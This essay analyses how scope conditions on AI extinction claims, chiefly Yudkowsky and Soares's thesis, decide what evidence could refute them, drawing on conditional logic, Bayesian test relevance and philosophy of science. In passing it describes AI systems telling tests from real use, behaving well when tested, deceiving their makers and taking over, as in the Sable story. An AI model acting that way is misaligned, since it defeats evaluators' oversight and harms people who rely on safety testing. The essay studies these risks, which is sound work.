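# How Scope Conditions on AI Risk Claims Determine What Evidence Could Count Against Them

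## Catastrophic-risk claims and the conditions attached to them

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most or all of humanity. They usually claim this under certain conditions rather than of every possible AI. The catastrophe follows, they say, if engineers build a machine of a certain ability, by certain methods, knowing no more than they know now, or if governments do nothing in the meantime. Checking such a claim has to start with its conditions, because they determine which events the claim is about.

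The best-known recent catastrophic-risk claim is a sentence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. They write that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds "an artificial superintelligence" with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

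### The parts of the thesis

In a conditional claim of the form "if A, then C", A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. The antecedent here specifies who builds, what they build, how they build it, and what they know when they build it.

The condition on who does the building restricts almost nothing. "Any company or group" includes careful laboratories as well as reckless ones, so pointing to a builder with good intentions doesn't answer the thesis. The same breadth means that a single builder anywhere who met the other conditions and left humanity alive would prove the thesis wrong.

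The "what" is superintelligence, which the book describes as a machine that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task", as quoted in Jakub Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus also quotes a more demanding description, "smarter than humanity collectively". A machine could beat any single chemist at chemistry and any single general at strategy, meeting the first description, and still lose to eight billion people who pool their efforts. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, from the same year, omits the "almost" and describes an AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities". Kraus notes that the book's warning is not about any AI that existed when he wrote.

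The remaining two components, technique and knowledge, make little sense without some idea of how engineers build AI systems today.

### What "current techniques" and "present understanding" refer to

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells, that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for a given input. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues contrast neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with ordinary software, whose instructions engineers write by hand. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns from trillions of words of text to predict which words come next.

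Gradient descent sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the output is useless. The training program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the right answer more likely. Then it moves every weight a small step in that direction. If L is the error and w is one weight, the new value is w − η(∂L/∂w), where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error as w changes and η is a small number that sets the step size. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) puts the number of repetitions in the billions. The first long phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

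Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the training program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more frequent and penalized ones rarer. Some scores reflect human preferences between answers, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from this later phase and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from making models bigger. The "current techniques" the book refers to were therefore changing in the year it was published.

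Yudkowsky and Soares do not tie the thesis to language models either. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they say of the book, "We wrote it to warn people about superintelligence." Language models get the attention because they are the approach that currently works.

The knowledge condition rests on the fact that gradient descent produces working systems that their makers cannot read. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". An engineer can read a conventional program line by line, but as Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behavior they encode. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give a flat "No" to the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs.

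The next step in the argument is misalignment, which means that an AI has aims different from those its makers intended. "Aims" here does not imply feelings. The chess program Stockfish aims to win in the sense that it protects its queen and lays traps. MIRI distinguishes two ways a more general system's aims can go wrong. Developers may choose a bad goal (a failure of outer alignment), or they may fail to instill the goal they chose (a failure of inner alignment). MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem because training works on behavior that developers can observe and gives them no way to check what produces it. MIRI compares the problem to human appetite. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate well, but it produced a taste for sweet and fatty foods, which served nutrition until people invented junk food.

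Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try clever test cases and make changes. This is a fair objection to the analogy. It also affects how to read the thesis, because the current techniques include testing and correction by engineers.

In the consequent, "everyone" is literal, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten would fall short of it. The claim sets no deadline for "will die", so it could still be true after a superintelligence had run for a year without hurting anyone.

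### What a scope condition is

A scope condition limits a claim to stated circumstances. For example, the claim "water boils at 100 °C at sea-level pressure" applies only at that pressure, so water boiling at 90 °C on a mountain is not evidence against it.

Rules can have scope conditions too. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a treaty could currently treat the training of an AI separately from its use, because the two happen in separate phases. They call this separation "a contingent and temporary fact about how current AI works", and warn that the drafters would have to be ready to revise the treaty if the algorithms changed. A treaty that suits today's systems might be useless for a system that keeps learning while it runs.

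A hedge differs from a scope condition in that it weakens a claim without changing which cases the claim covers. *Book Review*, posted on the site GreaterWrong, restates the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with its conditions on technique and circumstances in brackets, and proposes only one change, adding "probably" before "dies". If somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and knowledge and humanity came through unharmed, the book's version would be false, while the reviewer's would be much less plausible but might still be defensible as a statement about the odds. MIRI also uses the softer form, calling extinction "the expected outcome" under nearly the same conditions as the book's. Readers who take "with current techniques" as a polite way of saying "maybe" misread the book, because Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of the outcome when their conditions are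 met.

A definition of superintelligence, such as "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", limits a claim only when the claim uses the term as a condition, as in "if anyone builds a superintelligence". Changing the definition can then change the claim's scope without changing its wording. If superintelligence means smarter than all of humanity together, fewer machines qualify than if it means smarter than each person individually, so fewer machines could be used to test the claim.

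Yudkowsky and Soares decline to forecast when dangerous AI will arrive. "We do not pretend to be able to make hard calls," they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, and the arrival date is their example of a hard call. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said when the first bomb would be ready. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's estimate for the first truly general AI fell from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 within two years. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2040, some forecasters will have been wrong, but this will not count against Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, because it gives no date.

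People often blur this distinction when they give probabilities of doom. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. That figure is unconditional. The chance of death by a superintelligence built under the book's conditions is the chance that someone builds one under those conditions, multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if someone does. If the first number is 50 percent and the second is 95 percent, the product is 47.5 percent. For the product to reach 99.5 percent, both numbers must be at least that high. Someone who expects governments to stop the project, or the science to improve first, can therefore accept the book's thesis entirely and still reject the figure Yudkowsky gave Roose.

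### Kinds of condition

The conditions people attach to claims about AI risk restrict different things. The table gives one published claim for each kind of condition. The claim in the capability row is that risk is low.

| Kind | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Yudkowsky and Soares: a superintelligence would kill everyone | Its builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" |
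| Knowledge | Yudkowsky and Soares, in Kraus's quotation: the challenge of aligning a superintelligence "is not surmountable" | People have roughly "humanity's current level of knowledge and skill" |
| Capability | Bengio and colleagues: AI systems do not pose a risk of escaping all human control | The systems "lack the capabilities", as current ones did in the report's judgment |
| Human conduct | MIRI's research leadership: the chance of extinction is "upward of 90%" | Governments make no "aggressive near-term policy response" |
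| Date | MIRI's research scientists: smarter-than-human AI would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" | Someone develops it "this decade" |

The capability row and Anthropic's risk report on its own models both show that reassuring claims carry conditions just as alarming ones do. Bengio and colleagues based their judgment on evidence published before December 2025 and did not present it as permanent. They noted that systems were getting better at operating autonomously. They also found it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could cause evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities. The condition behind this reassurance could therefore lapse without anyone noticing at the time.

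Conditions about conduct are the easiest to leave unstated. The if-clause of the book's thesis contains none, yet Yudkowsky and Soares describe the thesis as an extrapolation from today's "knowledge, evidence, and institutional conduct", so the way companies and governments behave is one of their reasons for believing it. Kraus makes a related complaint about the book's story of an AI named Sable that takes over the world. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and no meaningful regulation exists. Kraus finds these assumptions already unrealistic, and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. Other writers include conditions about conduct in the claim itself, including Joseph Carlsmith in his work on power-seeking AI and Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2022 that AI takeover was likely "without specific countermeasures".

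Dates are awkward because they can serve as either conditions or forecasts. MIRI uses a date as a condition when it writes of AI "developed this decade", and makes a forecast a few lines earlier, where it says it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades off. The forecast could prove wrong without counting against the conditional claim. MIRI expects that safe ways to build such an AI exist in principle, but that nobody will achieve them soon. Soares, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, likewise included "anytime soon" alongside the conditions on methods and understanding. In both cases, the date condition presumably stands in for how little anyone will have learned by then. If the science moved unexpectedly fast, an AI built in 2029 would meet MIRI's date condition even though the reason for that condition no longer applied.

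Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled, one of which is what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Techniques, understanding and government behavior may change in that time, and any of these changes could mean that the conditions attached to a claim no longer hold. Such a change could also give the claimant an excuse for never being wrong. The question for each kind of condition is therefore what anyone could observe that would count against the claim.

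## How evidence can count against a conditional claim

An electrician warns a visitor, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock." If the visitor touches the wire and feels nothing, that refutes the claim, because the condition (A) held and the consequence (C) did not. If the visitor stays away, or the owner tears the wire out of the wall, the claim becomes inapplicable and nobody learns whether it was right. Finding out that the electrician's voltage tester was broken would undercut the claim. The wire could still be live, but the visitor would no longer have the reason the electrician seemed to give for believing the warning.

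Evidence can bear on Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis in all three ways. If someone built a superintelligence with roughly current techniques and understanding, and people went on living, that would refute the thesis. The thesis would not apply to a superintelligence built by a method that its makers understood thoroughly. But if one laboratory used a safer method, the thesis would still apply to a rival that used the old one a year later. Today, critics can undercut the thesis. Kraus's objection to the comparison with evolution, for example, weakens one reason for expecting misaligned AI, but it does not show that engineers would get the AI's aims right.

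Survival would weaken but not refute a version of the thesis hedged with "probably", and the size of the effect depends on the rival view. Suppose one person puts the chance of death at 95 percent if A holds, and a rival puts it at 10 percent. Survival then has a probability of 5 percent on the first view and 90 percent on the second, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 18. Someone who had given the first view 90 percent and the second 10 percent should lower their confidence in the first to about 33 percent. Claims hedged with "other things being equal" are even harder to refute, because they can remain true in a case where A holds and C does not, as Smith argues in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*.

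### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable but further information, called a defeater, could force the reasoner to give it up. His *Defeasible Reasoning* uses swans to explain the two main kinds of defeater. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to deny the conclusion. An ornithologist named Herbert's report that not all swans are white is also a rebutting defeater, although Herbert could be mistaken.

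Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the listener's reason for relying on Herbert's word. It is no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

Refutation is thus the extreme case of rebuttal, in which the evidence settles the question, as the black swan does. Herbert's testimony only makes one answer less likely. Until someone builds a superintelligence, any rebutting evidence against the thesis will be more like Herbert's testimony.

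In Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated. Readers who reject the comparison with evolution therefore still have to consider MIRI's separate point that training gives developers no way to check what produces a model's behavior. A defeated argument can also be restored. If we discount Herbert's testimony because of what Simon says, and Simon proves to be a liar, Herbert's testimony counts again.

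Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutting defeater has force only in combination with the reasoner's beliefs about what the original belief was based on. Casullo (2018) rejects this in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. On either view, a critic needs to know which reasons the claimant relies on. For example, refuting an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares never used would not weaken their case.

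### The "if" of elementary logic

Logic textbooks teach a simple reading of "if A, then C", called the material conditional. It is false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. It is therefore true whenever A is false. If nobody ever touches a wire, then on this reading "if you touch it, you will get a shock" and "if you touch it, you will feel nothing" are both true.

This causes few problems in mathematics, for which Gottlob Frege devised his logic in 1879. It causes more in uncertain, practical matters, where people often think A unlikely and still need to tell sensible conditionals from silly ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of Sue, who has a 10 percent chance of being offered a job and, if she gets the offer, a 10 percent chance of declining it. Read as a material conditional, "if Sue gets the offer, she will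 decline" has a probability of 91 percent, because it is true in the 90 percent of cases where she gets no offer and the 1 percent where she gets one and declines.

On this reading, "if anyone builds a superintelligence with current techniques, everyone will die" becomes more probable whenever a government makes such a machine harder to build. The same is true of "if anyone builds a superintelligence with current techniques, nobody will be hurt", and a perfectly enforced ban would make both claims certain.

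Timothy Williamson argued in 2020 that the material conditional gives the best account of what "if" means, and that the ordinary habit of supposing A and then judging C is a useful but fallible shortcut. He imagines a damaged nuclear plant where warning lights are wired to a detector. If the detector works, the lights are red when the core is overheating and green when it is not. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees only a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees only a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Both have reasoned well, but a controller who supposes that the detector works cannot accept both reports. Read as material conditionals, the reports are compatible and together imply that the detector is broken.

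The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that such cases are unusual and that the material reading fails in common cases. Suppose a doctor thinks you are unlikely to become seriously ill if you catch a virus. A material conditional can be improbable only when its antecedent is probable, so on that reading the doctor's opinion implies that you will probably catch the virus.

*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) defends the material reading more narrowly, for lawlike statements that one can paraphrase with "whenever". The thesis does sound somewhat like "whenever anyone builds such a machine, everyone dies". But even if the paper is right about meaning, the material reading is a poor guide to evidence, because it makes any law whose condition is never met true, however absurd the law is.

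### Conditional probability

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people who argue about "if A, will C?" add A hypothetically to what they know, and then ask how likely C is. The answer is the conditional probability of C given A:

P(C given A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

Suppose someone assigns a 50 percent probability to A being false, 40 percent to A and C both being true, and 10 percent to A being true and C false. A then has a 50 percent probability of being true, and C is also true in 40 of those 50 percentage points, so P(C given A) is 80 percent.

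This reading makes sense of inapplicability because the cases in which A is false drop out of the calculation. Ramsey wrote that if A turns out false, these degrees of belief "are rendered void" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*). A conditional bet works the same way. The bettor wins if A and C both happen, loses if A happens without C, and gets the stake back if A never happens. People's intuitions seem to fit this reading, since participants in the experiments discussed in *Indicative conditionals, conditional probabilities, and the "defective truth-table"* treated a conditional with a false antecedent as neither true nor false.

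The two readings are related by the formula

P(material conditional) = P(not A) + P(A) × P(C given A)

The entry on indicative conditionals gives the example of travelers who wonder whether snow will block their road. They put the chance of snow at 50 percent and the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows at 20 percent. The material conditional "if it snows, the road will be impassable" then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 percent. When a better forecast lowers the chance of snow to 25 percent, the probability of the material conditional rises to 80 percent. The conditional probability of an impassable road given snow stays at 20 percent, as it should, because the new forecast contains no information about how snow affects the road.

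Much of the news about AI resembles that forecast. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* report that superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it that July. The miss is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but not in itself a reason to think a superintelligence would be more or less deadly. Likewise, a treaty that made superintelligence less likely would lower the overall chance of extinction but leave P(C given A) unchanged.

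Some evidence affects both the probability that a superintelligence is built and the probability that it would be dangerous if built. If companies abandoned a project because their prototypes kept deceiving them, a superintelligence would become less likely, but there would be more reason to expect one to be dangerous.

### When a test may be irrelevant

Safety tests on existing AI systems might lower P(C given A), but only if those systems resemble the machine that the claim is about. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much doubt about that resemblance matters. All its probabilities assume that A holds, so "the claim is true" means that C would follow.

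An AI system takes a safety test. If the system is relevant to the claim, it passes with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if the claim is false. If the system is irrelevant, it passes with probability 0.5 either way. Let r be the probability that it is relevant, and assume that r doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Then

P(pass, if the claim is true) = 0.2r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 − 0.3r

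P(pass, if the claim is false) = 0.8r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.3r

The likelihood ratio for a pass is the first number divided by the second. When r is 0.5, it is 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54.

A prior of 90 percent is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 4.85 to 1, or a probability of about 83 percent. A failed test inverts the ratio, so it moves the odds in the opposite direction.

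| Probability of relevance | Ratio for a pass | A pass lowers 90% to | Ratio for a failure | A failure raises 90% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 69% | 4.00 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 83% | 1.86 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 89% | 1.13 | 91% |

The model adapts one that Bovens and Hartmann built for scientific measurement in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomizer. In their numerical example, a favorable report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8 if the instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and to 3/4 if it is certain to be reliable.

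Doubt about relevance weakens favorable and unfavorable evidence alike. A critic who dismisses a deceptive chatbot as too primitive to matter cannot then treat a well-behaved chatbot of the same kind as strong evidence. Likewise, a proponent cannot treat failures as fully relevant and passes as barely relevant. Using the table's figures, such a proponent's confidence would go from 90 percent to 97 percent after a failure and to 89 percent after a pass. If the test is relevant, the proponent should expect a pass 26 percent of the time, so their average confidence after the test would be about 95 percent. But nobody can reasonably expect a test to make them more confident on average, because they should then already be more confident.

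A failure can legitimately count for more than a pass, but only if the pass rates justify it. Suppose a dangerous system would usually recognize the test and behave well, so that it passes with probability 0.9, while a safe one passes with probability 0.95. If the prior probability that the system is dangerous is 90 percent, a pass lowers it only to 89.5 percent, while a failure raises it to nearly 95 percent. Because failures are rare, the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is still 90 percent.

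Passing more tests does not always count more strongly against the claim. Suppose that relevance has a probability of 0.5 and that an irrelevant system always passes, perhaps because it is too weak to do anything dangerous. One pass lowers confidence in the claim from 90 percent to 86, but ten passes on separate tests of the same system lower it from the same starting point only to 89. Even if the claim is false, a relevant system has only about an 11 percent chance of passing all ten, so a perfect record is mostly evidence that the system was irrelevant. Bovens and Hartmann found the same effect with instruments, where a second favorable report from one doubtful instrument can reduce confidence in the hypothesis.

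### Extinction leaves no one to confirm the claim

If the thesis is true and someone meets its conditions, no human will be left to record that Yudkowsky and Soares were right. One might conclude that survival provides no evidence about the thesis, since survivors could not have observed anything else.

Research on natural disasters faces a similar problem. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records lead people to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has a 50 percent chance of no eruption and a 5 percent chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors should therefore find eruptions in about one period in eleven (5 out of 55), although the true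 rate is one in two.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimates upward. Their long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent eruptions would probably have ended the human line. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from safety and could have discovered that everyone there had died. The Martian and a person on Earth know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

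Thomas's argument applies equally well to a superintelligence. If one were built under the thesis's conditions and people were still alive after it had run for decades, a Martian would count that against the thesis, and so should everyone else. Humanity's survival so far doesn't count against it, because nobody has yet met those conditions.

The practical difficulty is in confirming the claim. If proponents waited for the predicted outcome, the confirmation would come too late to help anyone. They have to rely on earlier signs, such as failed tests on weaker systems, and the relevance of those signs is open to doubt.

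### The missing deadline

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that "everyone will die," they plainly mean deaths that the machine causes, since everyone now alive will die eventually with or without AI. But they set no deadline, so it is unclear how long people must go on living after A before the claim is refuted.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how confidence should change while someone waits for an event that may never come. A tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. Buses come every half hour, but only 60 percent of routes still run this late. If the bus is running, it is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If L is the starting probability, and i of the n intervals have passed without a bus, the probability that it will still come is

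L(n − i) / (n − iL)

This gives 56 percent at 11:35, 43 percent at 11:45 and 20 percent at 11:55. Meanwhile, the chance that the bus will come in the next five minutes rises from 10 percent to 20 percent, because fewer intervals remain. A tourist who started out 100 percent certain would stay that certain, since setting L to 1 gives 1 at every step.

The tourist has an answer at midnight, but a claim without a deadline has no date that settles it. How quickly survival counts against such a claim depends on how soon the catastrophe would have come if the claim were true. Suppose again that the prior is 90 percent, and that humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year if the claim is true. Each year without a catastrophe then halves the odds on the claim, so confidence falls to 82 percent after one year, 22 percent after five and less than 1 percent after ten. If the chance of surviving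 halves only every twenty years, confidence is still 86 percent after ten years. When the yearly risk under the claim is constant, the probability of catastrophe in the coming year falls along with confidence in the claim, whereas at the bus stop the chance of an imminent arrival rises as midnight approaches.

A claimant who doesn't say how soon harm should follow once the condition is met can switch from predicting early harm to predicting late harm as years pass without any. This is one reason critics call such claims unfalsifiable. A long delay could still be a sensible prediction, for instance if a hostile AI needed people to run its power stations and chip factories for some time, but the claimant would have to predict the delay in advance.

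## Exact, vague and empty qualifiers in the philosophy of science

Natural scientists make conditional claims too, and philosophers of science have long argued about how the conditions work. An exact qualifier lets anyone tell which cases a claim covers. A vague qualifier settles some cases but leaves others in dispute. An empty qualifier excludes any case that would count against the claim, so the claim cannot fail. The wording alone may not show which kind a qualifier is, since "other things being equal" (often written in Latin as *ceteris paribus*) can be exact in one claim, vague in another and empty in a third.

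### Hempel's magnets

Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, describes breaking a bar magnet in two, which makes each half a magnet. If the halves hang from long thin threads, close together and at the same height, a physicist would expect them to swing into a straight line. But a strong external magnetic field could turn them parallel to each other, and a draft could also spoil the result. The theory of magnetism doesn't rule out drafts, so anyone who makes the prediction assumes, usually without saying so, that nothing else is moving the magnets. Hempel calls such an assumption a proviso.

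A proviso belongs to a particular use of a theory, not to the theory itself. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict how two stars will circle each other relies on the proviso that no force affects them except each other's gravity. If an unseen third star is also pulling on them, the prediction may fail without refuting the laws, because the proviso was false. The proviso can be false even if the astronomer has included every known force, because an unknown force could also make a difference.

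Adding "probably" does not remove the difficulty. Hempel points out that the theory of magnetism contains no figures for how often drafts or stray fields disturb hanging magnets. A physicist who wants to say that the magnets will probably line up has to get that probability from another source.

### False or empty

Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, turned the problem into a dilemma, which he credited to Hempel. His main example is the law of thermal expansion. When a metal bar of length L₀ warms by ΔT degrees, its length changes by

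ΔL = k × L₀ × ΔT

where k depends on the metal. For steel, k is about 0.000012 per degree Celsius, so a ten-meter bar that warms by 50 degrees grows by about six millimeters. It may grow less if someone is hammering on one end. As a statement about every metal bar, then, the law is false.

The obvious repair is to add "if nobody is hammering on the end". But a rigid case around the bar could also stop it from growing, so the law needs another exception. The hammering exception needs an exception too, since gentle taps might slide the bar along a slippery table without squeezing it. Even after listing as many exceptions as anyone can manage, the law is still false. One could replace the list with "in the absence of other relevant factors", but then the law seems to be empty. Lange worries that it would amount to the claim that the relation "holds when it holds".

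Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, deny that this was Hempel's problem and argue that his provisos can be exact. For the two stars, the proviso is that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other, which excludes every other influence without listing any. They think the dilemma does arise in fields such as economics. For example, when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price goes up, unless there is a natural disaster, buyers behave irrationally, or sellers don't know that demand has risen. Nobody has a short description that covers all the exceptions.

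The conditions in Lange's own example may have a short description. In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) replace his growing list with the single condition that nothing outside the bar exerts stress on its surface. Hammers and rigid cases both violate that condition. The list looked endless only because Lange wrote it in everyday words rather than the vocabulary of physics. He later conceded that if they were right about this law, the example did not serve his purposes.

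### The charge that nobody can test a hedged law

Earman and Roberts ask how a hedged law differs from astrology. An astrologer can claim that, other things being equal, the time of a person's birth determines their personality, and can then explain every failure by saying that only trained astrologers know when the connection holds. Scientists who share an unspoken sense of what counts as interference could do the same without noticing, if the whole profession changed its mind about which factors interfere as contrary results came in. Earman and Roberts think the only protection is to state what the law covers before testing it, without vague escape clauses.

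Three years later, they and Sheldon Smith extended the argument. Suppose the law is that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and a scientist has found an F. To predict that it will be a G, or even give a probability, the scientist has to assume that other things are equal in this case. If there is a way to check that assumption, the scientist can replace "other things being equal" in the law with the checkable condition. If there isn't, the scientist can always blame a failed prediction on the assumption, so the prediction is not an honest test of the law.

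Other philosophers had suggested that a hedged law is legitimate if its defenders can explain each exception with independent evidence. Earman and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly law, that white substances are safe to eat, other things being equal. Many white substances are safe, and every white poison has some chemical property that explains why it is dangerous, which chemists can confirm independently. A defender of the law can therefore explain every exception, but still has no reason to believe that whiteness makes anything safe. The example shows that people can defend a worthless claim with a series of true and well-supported excuses.

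They do not want scientists to stop using hedged sentences. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, can point to the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and to laboratory tests in which compounds from tobacco smoke make normal cells turn cancerous more often than usual. Those findings are precise and testable, and on this view the hedged sentence is a convenient abbreviation for them, so a listener who finds it too vague should ask for the findings.

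The argument's weak point is its assumption that a condition is either checkable or not. Often people can check a condition in most cases but have trouble with a few. A claim with such a condition can be tested in the clear cases, even if nobody can write down a rule for the rest.

### Lange's reply: is DNA a polymer?

Lange answered in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002) with an example from chemistry. According to the law of definite proportions, every sample of a chemical compound contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby, which consists of aluminum, oxygen and chromium, is an exception because chromium atoms replace aluminum atoms at random. One ruby can have five times as much chromium as another for the same amount of oxygen. Polyoxyethylene is also an exception, because its molecules are chains of repeated units with special groups at the two ends, and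 the proportions of the elements vary with the length of the chains.

A chemist could therefore hedge the law with "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that". This is vague, but under the more explicit wording "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer", DNA, whose proportions also vary, would count against the law. DNA is not a network solid, because it comes in separate molecules, and Lange argues that it is not strictly a polymer either, because its repeated units are not all identical.

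Under the vague wording, DNA would not count against the claim, because it resembles the standard exceptions in the features that make them exceptions. Its units are similar in size and replace one another in no fixed order, as in ruby. The molecule can be any length, as in polyoxyethylene, and the ends make up a smaller share of a longer one. A chemist could work this out from the structure of DNA before measuring its proportions.

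Lange also denies that explicit wording would give Earman and Roberts the guarantee they want. Chemists might all wrongly agree that DNA had always been a polymer in the original sense. Chemists do usually call DNA a polymer, but in a broader sense that allows several kinds of unit, so the meaning of an explicit term can change too.

He contrasts the chemists with a runner who claims they can run a mile in four minutes, except on a muddy track, or with an injured leg, "or something like that". The runner fails while healthy and on a dry track, then says that the race took place on the third Sunday in March and that this is relevantly similar to mud. Nothing about mud and injuries supports the comparison, so the hedge has become empty.

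A vague qualifier seems workable when people agree on some standard exceptions and on why they are exceptions. It works much less well in a young field, where people disagree about the reasons, because each side can find its own similarities between a new case and the standard exceptions.

### Strevens on hidden mechanisms

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that a hedged claim can have definite limits that nobody yet knows. He thinks that scientists who say "ravens are black, other things being equal" are talking about the particular mechanism that naturally colors ravens' feathers. The hedge limits the claim to cases where that mechanism operates without interference, so a raven that somebody has bleached white is not a counterexample.

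Strevens then imagines biologists who discover a population of gray ravens. The birds seem otherwise normal, so the biologists conclude that the claim was false. Decades later they learn that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of black feathers. Strevens thinks they should now say that the gray ravens were irrelevant all along, even though nobody could have stated the exception when the birds were discovered.

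He finds a similar pattern in astronomy. Cepheids are stars that brighten and dim regularly, and those with longer periods are more luminous. Several times, astronomers found a variable star that did not fit a formula for this relation, later learned that a different process caused its variation, and classified it as a new kind of star. They had evidence about the process as well as the misfit, so the reclassification was not just a way to protect the formula.

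A claim hedged in this way can still be false in many ways. The claim about ravens would be false if most ravens turned out to be naturally gray. Strevens also discusses the economists who believed after the Second World War that higher inflation brought lower unemployment. In the 1970s both rose. The relation might well have held if people's expectations about inflation had stayed constant, and a defender could try to add that condition. Strevens does not allow it, because what the economists set out to explain limits the conditions they can add later, and they had meant to describe the actual postwar economy, in which expectations could easily change.

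His account explains how a hedged claim can be true, but it is less useful for deciding what to believe before anyone knows whether something interfered. The biologists had no evidence of a pollutant when they found the gray ravens, so they were right to count the birds against the claim. Anyone who had insisted that something must have interfered, without knowing what, would have been right by luck.

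### Stated scope in the social sciences

Some social scientists recommend stating scope conditions, as Henry Walker and Bernard Cohen did in a 1985 article for sociologists, *Scope Statements: Imperatives for Evaluating Theory*. Scope conditions can help when two generalizations conflict. George Homans wrote in 1950 that the higher a person's rank in a group, the more closely that person follows its norms. Edwin Hollander argued in 1958 that people who have earned enough standing can get away with breaking the norms. These claims are hard to reconcile as universal laws. But both could be true if Homans's claim covers people who are still earning their standing and Hollander's covers people who already have it, and a researcher would then know which groups to study to test each claim.

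Karl Popper, who argued that scientific theories must be falsifiable, held that a theory is more testable the more it forbids. A theory with a narrower scope forbids less, but stating the scope still makes testing easier, because a theory with no stated scope often forbids nothing definite. If a theory based on studies of juries fails in a study of schoolchildren, its supporters can say it was never about children, its critics can say it was, and the study doesn't settle the dispute. Once the theorist says which groups the theory covers, both sides know before the study what a failure would mean.

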